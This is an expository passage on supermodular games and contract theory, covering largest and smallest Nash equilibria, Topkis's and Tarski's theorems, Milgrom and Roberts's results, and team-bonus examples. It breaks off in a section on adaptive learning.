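# Supermodular games and the largest Nash equilibrium in the analysis of incentives

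## Teams, bonuses and the problem of several equilibria

In a supermodular game, each player gains more from raising his own action when the other players raise theirs. Such games are common in economics. A depositor has more reason to withdraw his money from a bank when other depositors are withdrawing theirs, and a manufacturer has more reason to adopt an interface standard when others have adopted it. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, found the same structure in arms races, price competition and teamwork. Donald Topkis had introduced these games in 1979, and Xavier Vives had pointed out their importance for the study of industry.

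A supermodular game can have several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. They include a largest equilibrium, in which every player's action is at least as high as in any other, and a smallest, in which every player's action is at least as low.

The gap between the largest and smallest equilibria matters in practice to anyone who pays a group to do something together. Suppose an employer promises her staff a bonus if a joint project succeeds. Everybody may work because each expects the others to work, or nobody may work because each expects the others not to. Both outcomes are possible under the same contract, and its terms don't determine which one occurs.

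### Paying for success when effort is hidden

In contract theory, the principal sets the rewards and the agents choose actions in response. A principal who could observe her agents' effort could easily motivate them. She would pay each agent who worked slightly more than enough to compensate him for his effort, and each would then choose to work whatever his colleagues did.

Problems arise when the principal sees only the result. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982) studied this case and drew attention to free riding, which occurs because an agent bears the whole cost of his effort but gets only part of the benefit. Holmstrom also found that the principal has a use apart from supervision, because she can run a pay scheme that does not balance the budget, in which payments to the team need not add up to what it has produced. A bonus for success is one such scheme.

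Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) reduced the problem to a simple form in which the agents' effort decisions determine the probability that a project succeeds. Suppose a team has four agents, who choose at the same time whether to work or shirk. Working costs an agent 1 and shirking costs nothing. If 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 agents work, the project succeeds with probability 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 or 0.80, respectively. Success is worth 60 to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. She promises each agent i a nonnegative bonus bᵢ if the project succeeds. Everyone cares only about expected money.

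Write aᵢ = 1 if agent i works and aᵢ = 0 if he shirks, k for the number of others who work, and p(m) for the probability of success with m agents at work. Agent i's expected payoff is then

uᵢ = bᵢ · p(k + aᵢ) − aᵢ.

He controls aᵢ and his colleagues control k. Because k affects what his own effort earns him, he must guess what they will do to decide sensibly, and they must guess what he will do. The contract therefore creates a game among the four, which can be called the incentive game.

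### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is an action that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the others do. In symbols, aᵢ is a best response to the others' actions a₋ᵢ if uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every action a′ᵢ open to player i. A Nash equilibrium is a profile (a list with one action for each player) in which every action is a best response to the rest.

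Suppose the principal offers each of the four agents a bonus of 5. An agent's sums come out like this:

| Others at work | Chance of success if he shirks | Chance of success if he works | Difference | Net gain from working (5 × difference − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +1 |

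If the other three work, an agent gains 1 by working too, so "all work" is an equilibrium. If the other three shirk, he would lose 0.75 by working alone, so "all shirk" is an equilibrium as well. No profile in between survives. With three at work the fourth would want to join them, and with one or two at work those who work would rather stop. (There is also an equilibrium in which each agent works at random with probability of about 0.59. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, leave equilibria of this mixed kind aside, on the ground that they are unstable under a broad class of learning processes.)

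Nash equilibrium requires each player to guess the others' actions correctly. Two weaker ideas require less. The first is that a sensible player never takes a strongly dominated action, meaning one that pays strictly less than some other action whatever the others do. For instance, an agent with a bonus of 2 gains at most 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 from work that costs him 1, so shirking dominates. The second is to repeat this reasoning after ruling out dominated actions. A colleague with a bonus of 4 would work if all three others did, because he would gain 4 × 0.40 = 1.6. But once he works out that the first agent will shirk, he can count on at most two others working. He would then gain at most 4 × 0.20 = 0.8, so he shirks too.

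The other idea is rationalizability. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others, where that belief gives weight only to actions the others could justify in the same way. With bonuses of 5, both working and shirking are rationalizable, since each is a best response for someone who expects the others to do the same. Milgrom and Roberts thought such weaker concepts attractive for games that strangers play without precedent, where correct expectations are a strong assumption. A newly hired team may be in a similar position.

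### Ordering the actions

Calling one equilibrium "larger" than another requires an order on action profiles. Work counts as the higher action, and one profile is at least as high as another if no agent's action is lower in it. This relation is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric, so it is a partial order. Some pairs of profiles cannot be compared. For example, the first two agents work in (1,1,0,0) and the second and third work in (0,1,1,0), so neither profile is at least as high as the other.

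Any two profiles nevertheless have a lowest profile above them both, their join (written x ∨ y), and a highest profile below them both, their meet (x ∧ y). The join assigns each agent the higher of that agent's two actions, and the meet assigns the lower. The join of the two profiles just mentioned is (1,1,1,0) and the meet is (0,1,0,0). A lattice is an ordered set that contains a join and a meet for every pair of its elements. In a complete lattice, every non-empty subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The sixteen work-or-shirk profiles form a complete lattice. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form a lattice that is not complete, because the whole set has no upper or lower bound within itself.

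A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all x and y,

f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y).

If f is the probability of success, then for the same two profiles the left side is 0.40 + 0.10 and the right side is 0.20 + 0.20, so the inequality holds. A related condition is increasing differences. A function f(x, y) has increasing differences if, for any x higher than x′, the gain f(x, y) − f(x′, y) never falls as y rises. When x is a player's own action, y the actions of the others and f his payoff, this condition formalizes strategic complementarity, meaning that his gain from a higher action never falls when others take higher actions.

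Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, states that a function of several players' actions is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences between players and is supermodular in each player's own action. The second condition matters only when an action has several dimensions, such as a price and an advertising budget. If a player's actions lie on a line, the join and meet of any two actions are those same two actions, so the supermodularity inequality holds as an equality. For agents who either work or shirk, we therefore need to check only increasing differences.

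A supermodular game, in Milgrom and Roberts's definition, is one in which each player's actions form a complete lattice, his payoff is supermodular in his own action and has increasing differences in his own action and the others', and payoffs meet a mild continuity condition (automatic when the actions are finite in number). The team of four qualifies. Agent i's gain from working is

bᵢ · [p(k + 1) − p(k)] − 1,

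and the term in brackets runs through 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 as k goes from 0 to 3. It doubles with each extra colleague at work. Multiplying it by a bonus that is zero or positive cannot turn a rising sequence into a falling one, so every contract open to the principal creates a supermodular game. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, make the same observation for teams of any size, provided that efforts are complementary in this way and agents never have to pay the principal.

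The order of the actions is partly the modeller's choice, as Vives and Vravosinos stress. Ranking shirking above work for all four agents would keep the game supermodular and would only swap the largest and smallest equilibria. When work is the higher action, "all work" is the largest equilibrium under bonuses of 5 and "all shirk" is the smallest.

In order theory, an element of a set is largest if it is at least as high as every other element, and maximal if no other element is higher. A set may have many maximal elements but at most one largest. Suppose the team's technology is reversed, so that the first worker adds 0.40 to the chance of success and the next three add 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With bonuses of 6, exactly two agents work in every pure equilibrium, and they can be any two. There are therefore six pure equilibria, all maximal and none largest. Efforts in that team are substitutes,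 so the game is not supermodular. A supermodular game always has a largest equilibrium, which is then the only maximal one, so papers on contracts can use the two words interchangeably. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024), for example, uses "maximal Nash equilibrium" where an order theorist would say "largest".

### What is the contract worth?

With four bonuses of 5, the principal keeps 60 − 20 = 40 if the project succeeds. Her expected income is 0.80 × 40 = 32 when everyone works and 0.05 × 40 = 2 when everyone shirks. If she offered no bonuses, nobody would work and she could expect 0.05 × 60 = 3. The same contract can therefore raise her expected income more than tenfold or lower it, depending on whether the team works or shirks.

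The agents are also worse off when all shirk. Each then expects 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, compared with 0.80 × 5 − 1 = 3 when all work. The problem can arise even without a conflict of interest. Milgrom and Roberts describe a team of managers who each have the firm's profit as their payoff. The firm's best plan is an equilibrium among them, but if there are other equilibria, the managers may settle on one of those instead.

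A contract therefore has no definite value until we specify which equilibrium the agents will play. The principal's expected payoff is p(m) · (60 − b₁ − b₂ − b₃ − b₄), where m is the number of agents who work, and the bonuses alone do not determine m.

Many models assume that when there are several equilibria, the agents play the one that is best for the principal. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) assumes this for teams whose members choose how much effort to put into a joint project. Kambhampati (2024) does the same in a model where the principal does not know every action her two agents could take. In an earlier version of that work, *Robust Performance Evaluation* (2021), Kambhampati instead assumed that the agents play the equilibrium that is worst for the principal among those that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents. He argued that agents whose pay is linked may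 well talk to each other, and that the usual assumption is mainly a technical convenience, since it ensures that an optimal contract exists. That convenience is a weak reason to expect real workers to play the equilibrium the principal prefers.

For the team of four, the contract has a value of 32 if the principal assumes that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium. Kambhampati's earlier rule also gives 32, because all four agents prefer "all work". If she assumes the worst equilibrium without applying any such rule, the value is 2.

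The same disagreement appears in what a principal requires of a contract. Under partial implementation, the actions she wants need only form an equilibrium, "one of possibly many" in the words of *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023). Under unique implementation, they must form the only equilibrium. The paper gives an example with two agents whose effort costs are 1 each and a project that needs both tasks done. An agent who works always completes his task. If they shirk, the first agent still completes his with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 2/3. Bonuses of 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second are enough to make "both work" an equilibrium. To make it the only equilibrium, the principal has to raise the first agent's bonus to 3. The first agent is then willing to work even if the second shirks, and the second, knowing this,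 works as well.

The agents are indifferent between working and not working at exactly those bonuses, so the analysis needs a convention. Hoffman and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent works. Halac and colleagues instead require that everyone working be the only equilibrium once every bonus rises by any positive amount. Without such a convention there would be no cheapest contract, because a principal paying more than the threshold could always pay slightly less and still be above it. Halac and colleagues also note that, in their setting, requiring a unique equilibrium is equivalent to assuming that the agents will play the equilibrium with the lowest effort.

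For the team of four, partial implementation is easy. Equal bonuses of 2.5 make "all work" an equilibrium, since 2.5 × 0.40 just covers the cost of 1. Eliminating the "all shirk" equilibrium is much harder. Even if the principal gave away the entire 60 in equal shares of 15, a worker who worked while the others shirked would gain only 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 from effort that costs him 1, so "all shirk" would remain an equilibrium.

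## The theorems on the largest and smallest equilibria

A small table was enough to find the equilibria for four identical agents. Inspecting a table soon becomes impractical when the agents differ or have many actions, but in a supermodular game a simple procedure finds the largest and smallest equilibria. To find the largest, all players start at their highest actions and switch to best responses repeatedly until nobody wants to switch. Starting from the lowest actions gives the smallest.

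Take the project from before, which succeeds with probability 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 or 0.80 when zero to four agents work. This time effort costs the four agents 0.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 5, and the principal offers each of them a bonus of 10. An agent's net gain from working depends on how many others work:

| Agent | Cost | No others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +3.6 |
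| 2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −1.4 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | −4.5 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The process from the bottom starts with everyone shirking. Only agent 1 gains by working alone, so he switches. Agents 2, 3 and 4 would still lose by joining him, so the process stops with only agent 1 working. The process from the top starts with everyone working. Agent 4 loses 1 by working even with three colleagues, so he drops out. Agents 2 and 3 still have two colleagues each and gain 0.5 and 0.1 by working, so they stay, and the process stops with agents 1 to 3 working.

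No player wants to change strategy at either stopping point, so both are Nash equilibria. The theorems below show why the procedure always ends at equilibria in a supermodular game, and why no equilibrium lies above the larger stopping point or below the smaller.

### Rising best responses and fixed points

Topkis's monotonicity theorem concerns a single decision maker. Let f(x, y) be his payoff from choice x in circumstances y, and suppose that f is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and y. Let y ≥ y′, let x be a best choice at y, and let x′ be a best choice at y′. Then the join x ∨ x′ is also a best choice at y, and the meet x ∧ x′ is also a best choice at y′. The proof is a single chain:

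0 ≥ f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y) ≥ f(x ∨ x′, y′) − f(x, y′) ≥ f(x′, y′) − f(x ∧ x′, y′) ≥ 0.

The inequalities hold, from left to right, because x is best at y, by increasing differences, by supermodularity, and because x′ is best at y′. Both ends are zero, so everything in between is zero too, and the join and the meet do as well as the original choices. The largest best choice therefore never falls when y rises.

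B̄(x) is the profile in which every player takes his largest best response to the profile x, and B̲(x) is the profile of smallest best responses. By Topkis's theorem, with y as the other players' actions, both functions are nondecreasing.

The other ingredient is Tarski's fixed-point theorem. In *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, Tarski (1955) proved that every nondecreasing function f from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point x with f(x) = x, and that the fixed points form a complete lattice. He and Knaster had proved a version for families of sets in 1927, and he found the general theorem in 1939.

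To find the largest fixed point, let u be the least upper bound of all points x with f(x) ≥ x. Each such x lies at or below u, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), and f(u) is also an upper bound of these points. Because u is the least upper bound, u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is one of the points with f(x) ≥ x, and therefore f(u) ≤ u. Hence f(u) = u. Every fixed point satisfies f(x) ≥ x and so lies at or below u. The same argument with the order reversed gives the smallest fixed point.

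A fixed point of B̄ is a Nash equilibrium, since each player is playing a best response. Any equilibrium x satisfies B̄(x) ≥ x, because B̄(x) consists of the players' largest best responses to x and x itself consists of best responses. The largest fixed point of B̄ is therefore the largest equilibrium. In the team with unequal costs, only three profiles satisfy B̄(x) ≥ x: the one where nobody works, the one where only agent 1 works, and the one where agents 1 to 3 work. In their join, agents 1 to 3 work, which is the profile where the procedure stopped.

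Topkis proved most of these results in 1979. According to Milgrom and Roberts, he studied continuous supermodular games whose actions lie in finite-dimensional closed intervals. He showed that a player's best responses rise with the other players' actions and that pure equilibria exist, including a largest and a smallest one, and he gave an algorithm for finding them.

Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, proved the existence of an equilibrium without assuming, as the standard proofs do, that each player's payoff is quasiconcave in his own action. When the action is a single number, quasiconcavity means, roughly, that the payoff has no more than one peak. Vives also studied the order of the set of equilibria, which is a complete lattice in some games, and the stability of equilibria under repeated best responses. Milgrom and Roberts credit him too with showing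 that a supermodular game remains supermodular when players have private information about payoffs.

Milgrom and Roberts slightly weakened the definition of a supermodular game. Their more important contribution was to show that the largest and smallest equilibria bound much more than the set of equilibria.

### Theorem 5 and its proof

Let fₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ) be player n's payoff from action xₙ when the others take actions x₋ₙ. Milgrom and Roberts impose four conditions on each player:

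- (A1) His actions form a complete lattice.
- (A2) His payoff has a finite upper bound and is continuous in the others' actions. In his own action it is upper semicontinuous, so it may jump up, but not down, at the limit of a rising or falling sequence.
- (A3) His payoff is supermodular in his own action.
- (A4) His payoff has increasing differences in his own action and the others' actions.

When payoffs are smooth and actions range over intervals, (A3) and (A4) hold exactly when the cross-derivative of fₙ is nonnegative for any two components of player n's own action, and for any component of his action paired with any component of another player's.

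An action is serially undominated if it survives every round of deleting strongly dominated actions. Theorem 5 states that each player in a supermodular game has a largest and a smallest serially undominated action, and that the profile of largest ones and the profile of smallest ones are both Nash equilibria.

The proof starts with a lemma about one round of deletion. Suppose that the players' actions must lie between a lower profile x̲ and an upper profile x̄, and let bₙ be player n's largest best response to x̄. Consider an action zₙ that is not at or below bₙ. The lemma says that the meet bₙ ∧ zₙ strongly dominates zₙ as long as the others stay within the bounds. For any x between x̲ and x̄,

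fₙ(zₙ, x₋ₙ) − fₙ(bₙ ∧ zₙ, x₋ₙ)

≤ fₙ(zₙ, x̄₋ₙ) − fₙ(bₙ ∧ zₙ, x̄₋ₙ), by increasing differences,

≤ fₙ(bₙ ∨ zₙ, x̄₋ₙ) − fₙ(bₙ, x̄₋ₙ), by supermodularity,

< 0, because bₙ ∨ zₙ is higher than the largest best response bₙ.

When actions are single numbers, zₙ is higher than bₙ and their meet is bₙ. In this case, the lemma means that if a player does not gain by doing more than bₙ when the others do as much as they can, the player does not gain by it when they do less. The symmetric argument rules out every action that is not at or above the smallest best response to x̲.

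We define two sequences of profiles. The upper one starts from the top of the action set, ȳ⁰, and applies B̄ repeatedly, so that ȳ¹ = B̄(ȳ⁰), ȳ² = B̄(ȳ¹) and so on. The lower one starts from the bottom, y̲⁰, and applies B̲ in the same way. Since ȳ⁰ is the highest profile, ȳ¹ ≤ ȳ⁰. Applying the nondecreasing function B̄ to both sides gives ȳ² ≤ ȳ¹, and repeating this step shows that the upper sequence never rises. Likewise, the lower one never falls. By the lemma, every action that survives k rounds of deletion lies between y̲ᵏ and ȳᵏ. The lattice is complete, so the sequences have limits, y̲ and ȳ, and every serially undominated action lies between them.

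It remains to show that the limits are equilibria. Suppose ȳ is not one, so that some player n has an action xₙ with

fₙ(xₙ, ȳ₋ₙ) − fₙ(ȳₙ, ȳ₋ₙ) > 0.

By condition (A2), the gain must already be positive at some finite step k:

fₙ(xₙ, ȳᵏ₋ₙ) − fₙ(ȳₙᵏ⁺¹, ȳᵏ₋ₙ) > 0.

But ȳₙᵏ⁺¹ is by construction a best response to ȳᵏ, so this is impossible. The same reasoning applies to y̲. An equilibrium action is never dominated, so both limits survive all the deletions, and every other equilibrium lies between them.

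The bounds hold for rationalizable actions because a strongly dominated action is not a best response to any belief. Once players have discarded such actions, they assign them zero probability, and the next round of deletion follows in the same way. The bounds hold for correlated equilibria for a similar reason. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an action profile at random from a distribution the players know and privately tells each player his own part. No player gains by disobeying. A player told to take a strongly dominated action would disobey, whatever he inferred about the others, so the mediator never recommends one. Knowing this, players would also disobey a recommendation to take an action that the next round deletes.

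If the two limits coincide, the game has one equilibrium, and each player has only one rationalizable action. If the game is symmetric, both sequences start at symmetric profiles and stay symmetric, so the two extreme equilibria are symmetric. A modeller who shows that a symmetric supermodular game has only one symmetric pure equilibrium has therefore shown that it has no others. (Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 8 extends the same bounds to players who learn over time.)

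### Where continuity matters

Continuity is automatic for the team of four, whose sequences stop after a step or two. With a continuum of actions, the sequences may approach a limit without reaching it. Milgrom and Roberts give a version of Peter Diamond's search model in which traders look for one another. Suppose two traders choose efforts x and y between 0 and 2, and the first earns xy − x³/3 while the second earns xy − y³/3. The first trader's best response to y is √y. If both efforts start at 2, they fall to 1.41, 1.19, 1.09, 1.04 and so on towards 1, and (1, 1) is the largest equilibrium. If both start at 0, they stay there, and (0, 0) is the smallest equilibrium.

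The limit can fail to be an equilibrium if payoffs are discontinuous. Suppose that each of two players earns −(x − r(y))², where x is the player's own action and y is the other's, so the best response to y is r(y). Let r(y) be halfway between 1 and y when y is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs still have increasing differences, because r never falls as y rises. Starting from the highest action, 2, repeated best responses are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, converging to 1. But the best response to 1 is 0, so (1, 1) is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and the procedure reaches it only if it starts again from the limit.

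Tarski's theorem does not require continuity, so this game still has a largest equilibrium. Finding it by iteration may require many such restarts, in a transfinite sequence. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, turned Tarski's proof into a procedure of this kind.

Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, points out that continuous payoffs guarantee continuity of the largest best responses only along falling sequences, and of the smallest only along rising ones. This is just enough for Theorem 5, which uses largest best responses on the way down and smallest ones on the way up. The reverse combination can fail, as in one of his examples, where largest best responses climb from 0 towards 1, climb again from 1 towards 2, and then jump to 3.

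### What a higher bonus does

A principal usually wants to know what happens if she changes the contract. Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 6 applies when the change raises or lowers a parameter τ that has increasing differences with each player's own action, meaning that a higher τ never reduces a player's gain from choosing a higher action. The largest and smallest equilibria then never fall as τ rises. This follows from Tarski's formula. Raising τ raises the largest best responses, so more profiles satisfy B̄(x) ≥ x, and the least upper bound of a larger set cannot be lower.

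A higher bonus never reduces an agent's gain from working, so the bonus is a parameter of this kind. In the team with unequal costs, an equal bonus for everyone has the following effects:

| Bonus for each agent | Who works in the smallest equilibrium | Who works in the largest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Between 8 and 9.5 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 |
| Between 9.5 and 12.5 | Agent 1 | Agents 1 to 3 |
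| Between 12.5 and 15 | Agent 1 | All four |
| Above 15 | All four | All four |

Neither column decreases, but the gap between them opens, widens and then closes abruptly. With a bonus of 16, agent 1 gains 0.4 by working alone. Agent 2 then gains 0.1 by joining him, agent 3 gains 1.3 by joining both, and agent 4 gains 1.4 by joining all three. The procedure from the bottom therefore reaches the top, so "all work" is the only equilibrium.

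Vives and Vravosinos add that after an increase in such a parameter, best responses lead from any old equilibrium to a new one that is at least as high. The effect can depend on which equilibrium the team starts from. Raising the bonus from 12 to 13 brings in agent 4 if agents 1 to 3 are already working, but changes nothing if agent 1 is working alone.

Theorem 6 concerns actions and does not imply that the principal gains. If success is worth 60 to her, four bonuses of 16 cost more than success brings in, and her expected income is 0.80 × (60 − 64) = −3.2. If she expected the largest equilibrium, her best equal bonus would be 9.5, the point at which agent 3 is just willing to work, and her expected income would be 0.40 × (60 − 38) = 8.8. If she expected the smallest, no equal bonus would do better than paying nothing, which gives her an expected income of 3.

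### When the agents agree on the best equilibrium

Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 7 gives a further condition under which the players themselves prefer the largest equilibrium. If y and z are equilibria with y ≥ z, and a player's payoff from his lowest action rises when the others raise their actions, then he is at least as well off in y as in z.

In the proof, let sₙ be player n's lowest action. Since y is an equilibrium, player n's payoff there is at least his payoff from playing zₙ against y₋ₙ. The latter equals his payoff from sₙ against y₋ₙ plus his gain from moving from sₙ to zₙ. When the other players' actions fall from y₋ₙ to z₋ₙ, the payoff from sₙ does not rise, by assumption, and the gain does not rise, by increasing differences. The two terms then sum to his payoff in z, so his payoff in y is at least as large.

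In the team, an agent who shirks earns his bonus times the probability of success, which rises with the number of colleagues who work, so the condition holds for all four agents. With bonuses of 10, their expected payoffs are 0.6, 1, 1 and 1 in the smallest equilibrium and 3.6, 2.5, 2.1 and 4 in the largest. Agent 4 has the highest payoff in the largest equilibrium because he shirks while the others work, and he still collects his bonus if the team succeeds.

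If the condition holds for every player, the largest equilibrium is the best one for all of them. In other games, players' interests can conflict, as when a new technology has several adoption equilibria. Users poorly served by the old technology prefer the equilibrium with the most adopters, while users well served by it prefer the one with the fewest. The theorem covers only the players' preferences, so it doesn't apply to the customers of competing firms, who presumably don't share the firms' preference for the equilibrium with the highest prices.

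The best equilibrium can be inefficient. In the largest equilibrium of the search example, both traders choose effort 1 and each earns 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If both chose 2, each would earn 4 − 8/3 = 4/3, twice as much. Neither takes into account that his effort benefits the other. Milgrom and Roberts note that the largest equilibrium is inefficient whenever payoffs are smooth, each player benefits from the others' higher actions, and the equilibrium lies strictly below every player's maximum action. If everyone then raises his action slightly, each player loses almost nothing from his own change, since he was already at his optimum, and gains from the others' changes.

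The inefficiency is slightly different in the team, where effort is all or nothing. If agent 4 also worked, each of the others would gain 4 and he would lose 1. All four could be made better off only if he were compensated, but with compensation this would be easy.

### Weaker conditions

The theorems hold under a weaker condition than increasing differences, which restricts the sizes of payoff gains. The proof of Theorem 5 only uses which of two actions gives the higher payoff. Milgrom and Roberts therefore apply their results to any game that becomes supermodular after an increasing transformation of the payoffs, such as taking logarithms.

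In price competition, for example, a firm with unit cost c that charges p earns (p − c)·D, where demand D depends on all the firms' prices. The logarithm of its profit is log(p − c) + log D. The first term doesn't depend on rivals' prices, so the logarithm has increasing differences whenever log D does, which means that the firm's demand doesn't become more elastic as rivals raise their prices. Several standard demand functions satisfy this condition. For some of them, including linear and logit demand, Milgrom and Roberts show that only one equilibrium exists, and a rise in one firm's cost then raises every firm's price.

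Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for best choices to rise with a parameter. It replaces increasing differences with the single-crossing property. If a higher action is at least as good as a lower one, it must remain so when the others raise their actions, and if it is strictly better, it must remain strictly better. Suppose an agent's net gain from working goes from −1 to +2, +1 and then +3 as more of his colleagues work. This violates increasing differences, because the gain drops from 2 to 1, but it satisfies single crossing, because the gain stays positive once it becomes positive. A similar condition, quasisupermodularity, replaces supermodularity for actions with several dimensions.

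These conditions are less robust than the originals because, as Vives and Vravosinos note, the sum of two functions that satisfy them may not satisfy them. If a player is unsure which of two games he is in, his expected payoff may therefore lack the single-crossing property even though his payoff in each game has it. Amir and Rietzke (2025) show in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* that Milgrom and Shannon's conditions can be relaxed considerably for comparisons between two cases, so a principal comparing only two contracts may not need the full conditions.

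A game that keeps only part of the single-crossing property may have a largest equilibrium but no smallest one. *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities* (Yu, 2024) studies such games. In one of them, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1. Player 2 is indifferent among all outcomes. Player 1's payoff is his own number if player 2's number is at most 1/2, and zero otherwise. A higher choice by player 2 never makes player 1 prefer a lower number, but it can turn a strict preference for a higher number into indifference. The largest equilibrium is (1, 1). There is no smallest equilibrium, because (1, 0) and (0, 0.6) are both equilibria and the only profile below both is (0, 0), which is not an equilibrium since player 1 would switch to 1.

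### Reversing one player's order

The theory also covers some games in which one player wants to do less when the other does more. Suppose a project with two agents succeeds with probability 0.2 if nobody works, 0.7 if one does and 0.9 if both do. Effort costs an agent 1, and each agent receives a bonus of 3 if the project succeeds. An agent gains 0.5 on net by working alone and loses 0.4 by joining a colleague who already works, so in each pure equilibrium exactly one agent works.

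This game is not supermodular with the usual order, but it becomes so if we call shirking the higher action for agent 2 and keep the usual order for agent 1. The largest equilibrium is then the one in which agent 1 works and agent 2 shirks, and the smallest is the reverse. A version of Theorem 7 also applies. The agent who works expects 1.1 and the one who shirks expects 2.1, so each prefers the equilibrium that is worse for the other. Vives used the same reversal for two firms that choose quantities.

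The trick fails for three or more players who all respond negatively to one another, because no assignment of orders makes every pair opposite. Tarski's theorem does not help directly either, because a decreasing function need not have a fixed point. For example, the function that swaps 0 and 1 has none. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* points out that it is easy to construct games with strategic substitutes and no pure equilibrium.

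Vives and Vravosinos observe that if a modeller could pick the order after seeing the equilibria, most games would count as games with strategic complementarities. The classification would then have very little predictive power. In a team, at least, it is natural to order actions by effort.

### Equilibria between the extremes

Zhou proved in 1994 that the pure equilibria of a supermodular game, including those between the largest and the smallest, form a complete lattice. Yu (2024), in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games*, found that the proof relied on a false statement about closed sets in lattices. Yu repaired the proof and extended the result to games in which one player's choice can restrict what another may choose.

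A complete lattice of equilibria need not be a sublattice of the set of profiles, so the join of two equilibria may fail to be an equilibrium. Suppose a team of three succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.6 when zero, one, two or three agents work. Each agent gets a bonus of 10 for success, and working costs agents 1, 2 and 3 1, 1 and 2 respectively. Agents 1 and 2 are indifferent about working unless both of the others work, in which case they want to work. Agent 3 works only if both of the others do. The equilibria are "nobody works", "agent 1 works alone", "agent 2 works alone" and "all work". In the join of the second and third, agents 1 and 2 work and agent 3 does not, but agent 3 would then want to work too. The smallest equilibrium above both is "all work".

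Players may also randomize. Echenique (2000), in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities*, orders mixed strategies by first-order stochastic dominance. One strategy is at least as high as another if, for every action, it is at least as likely to yield that action or a higher one. When each player's actions lie on a line, the game with mixed strategies is again supermodular, so its equilibria form a complete lattice, and the largest and smallest are pure. The argument fails when actions have several dimensions, because the mixed strategies no longer form a lattice. Theorem 5 still bounds every mixed equilibrium, because players randomize only over serially undominated actions.

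The team with unequal costs and bonuses of 10 has one mixed equilibrium. Agent 1 works, agent 4 shirks, agent 2 works with probability 0.9 and agent 3 with probability 0.5. Higher bonuses lower both probabilities, to about 0.58 and 0.25 at bonuses of 12, because each of these two agents stays indifferent only if the other works less often. Theorem 6 does not apply to equilibria between the largest and the smallest. Vives and Vravosinos report Echenique's result that an equilibrium is unstable if it varies continuously with a parameter like the bonus but does not always move up with it. This is a reason not to expect teams to settle on the mixed equilibrium.

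### Bounds that exclude nothing

The theorems are more useful when the bounds are closer together, and Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that in some games the bounds are too wide to help. One such game is the team of four identical agents with bonuses of 5. Its two extreme equilibria are "all work" and "all shirk", so the theorems rule out no profile.

Olszewski gives an even starker example, adapted from Milgrom and Roberts's team of managers. Two players choose efforts between 0 and 1, and each receives the lower of the two efforts minus c times his own, where c is between 0 and 1. A player loses c for each unit by which he exceeds the other's effort and 1 − c for each unit by which he falls short, so his only best response is to match it. Every pair of equal efforts is therefore an equilibrium. Even a principal who knew the payoffs and trusted the players to be rational could not tell whether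 to expect no effort, full effort or something in between. To narrow the range, she would need to know something about how the players form their expectations.

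## Learning and computation by repeated best responses

Players often form their expectations from experience. An agent who has spent months with the same colleagues knows roughly how often they work and can adjust his effort accordingly. The procedure that finds the largest and smallest equilibria is then a rough model of behaviour, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the others' recent actions.

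In the oldest model of this kind, from Cournot's 1838 study of competing firms, each player expects the others to repeat their last actions. Milgrom and Roberts found this model unsatisfying because such players can keep making predictable mistakes without noticing. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player expects the others to choose each action with the same frequency as in the past. Robinson proved that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. Shapley then found a finite two-player game that is not zero-sum in which fictitious play cycles forever.

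### Adaptive play

Milgrom and Roberts proved a result that covers a very large class of learning rules. They call a process of play adaptive if, for every date T, there is a later date after which each player's action lies within the range of actions he could justify by the others' play since T. He can justify an action if no single alternative would earn more against every profile in the smallest interval containing that play. For example, if a firm's two rivals charged 2 and 5 in one period and 3 and 4 in another, the firm may respond to the prices 2 and 4, although it has never seen that pair.

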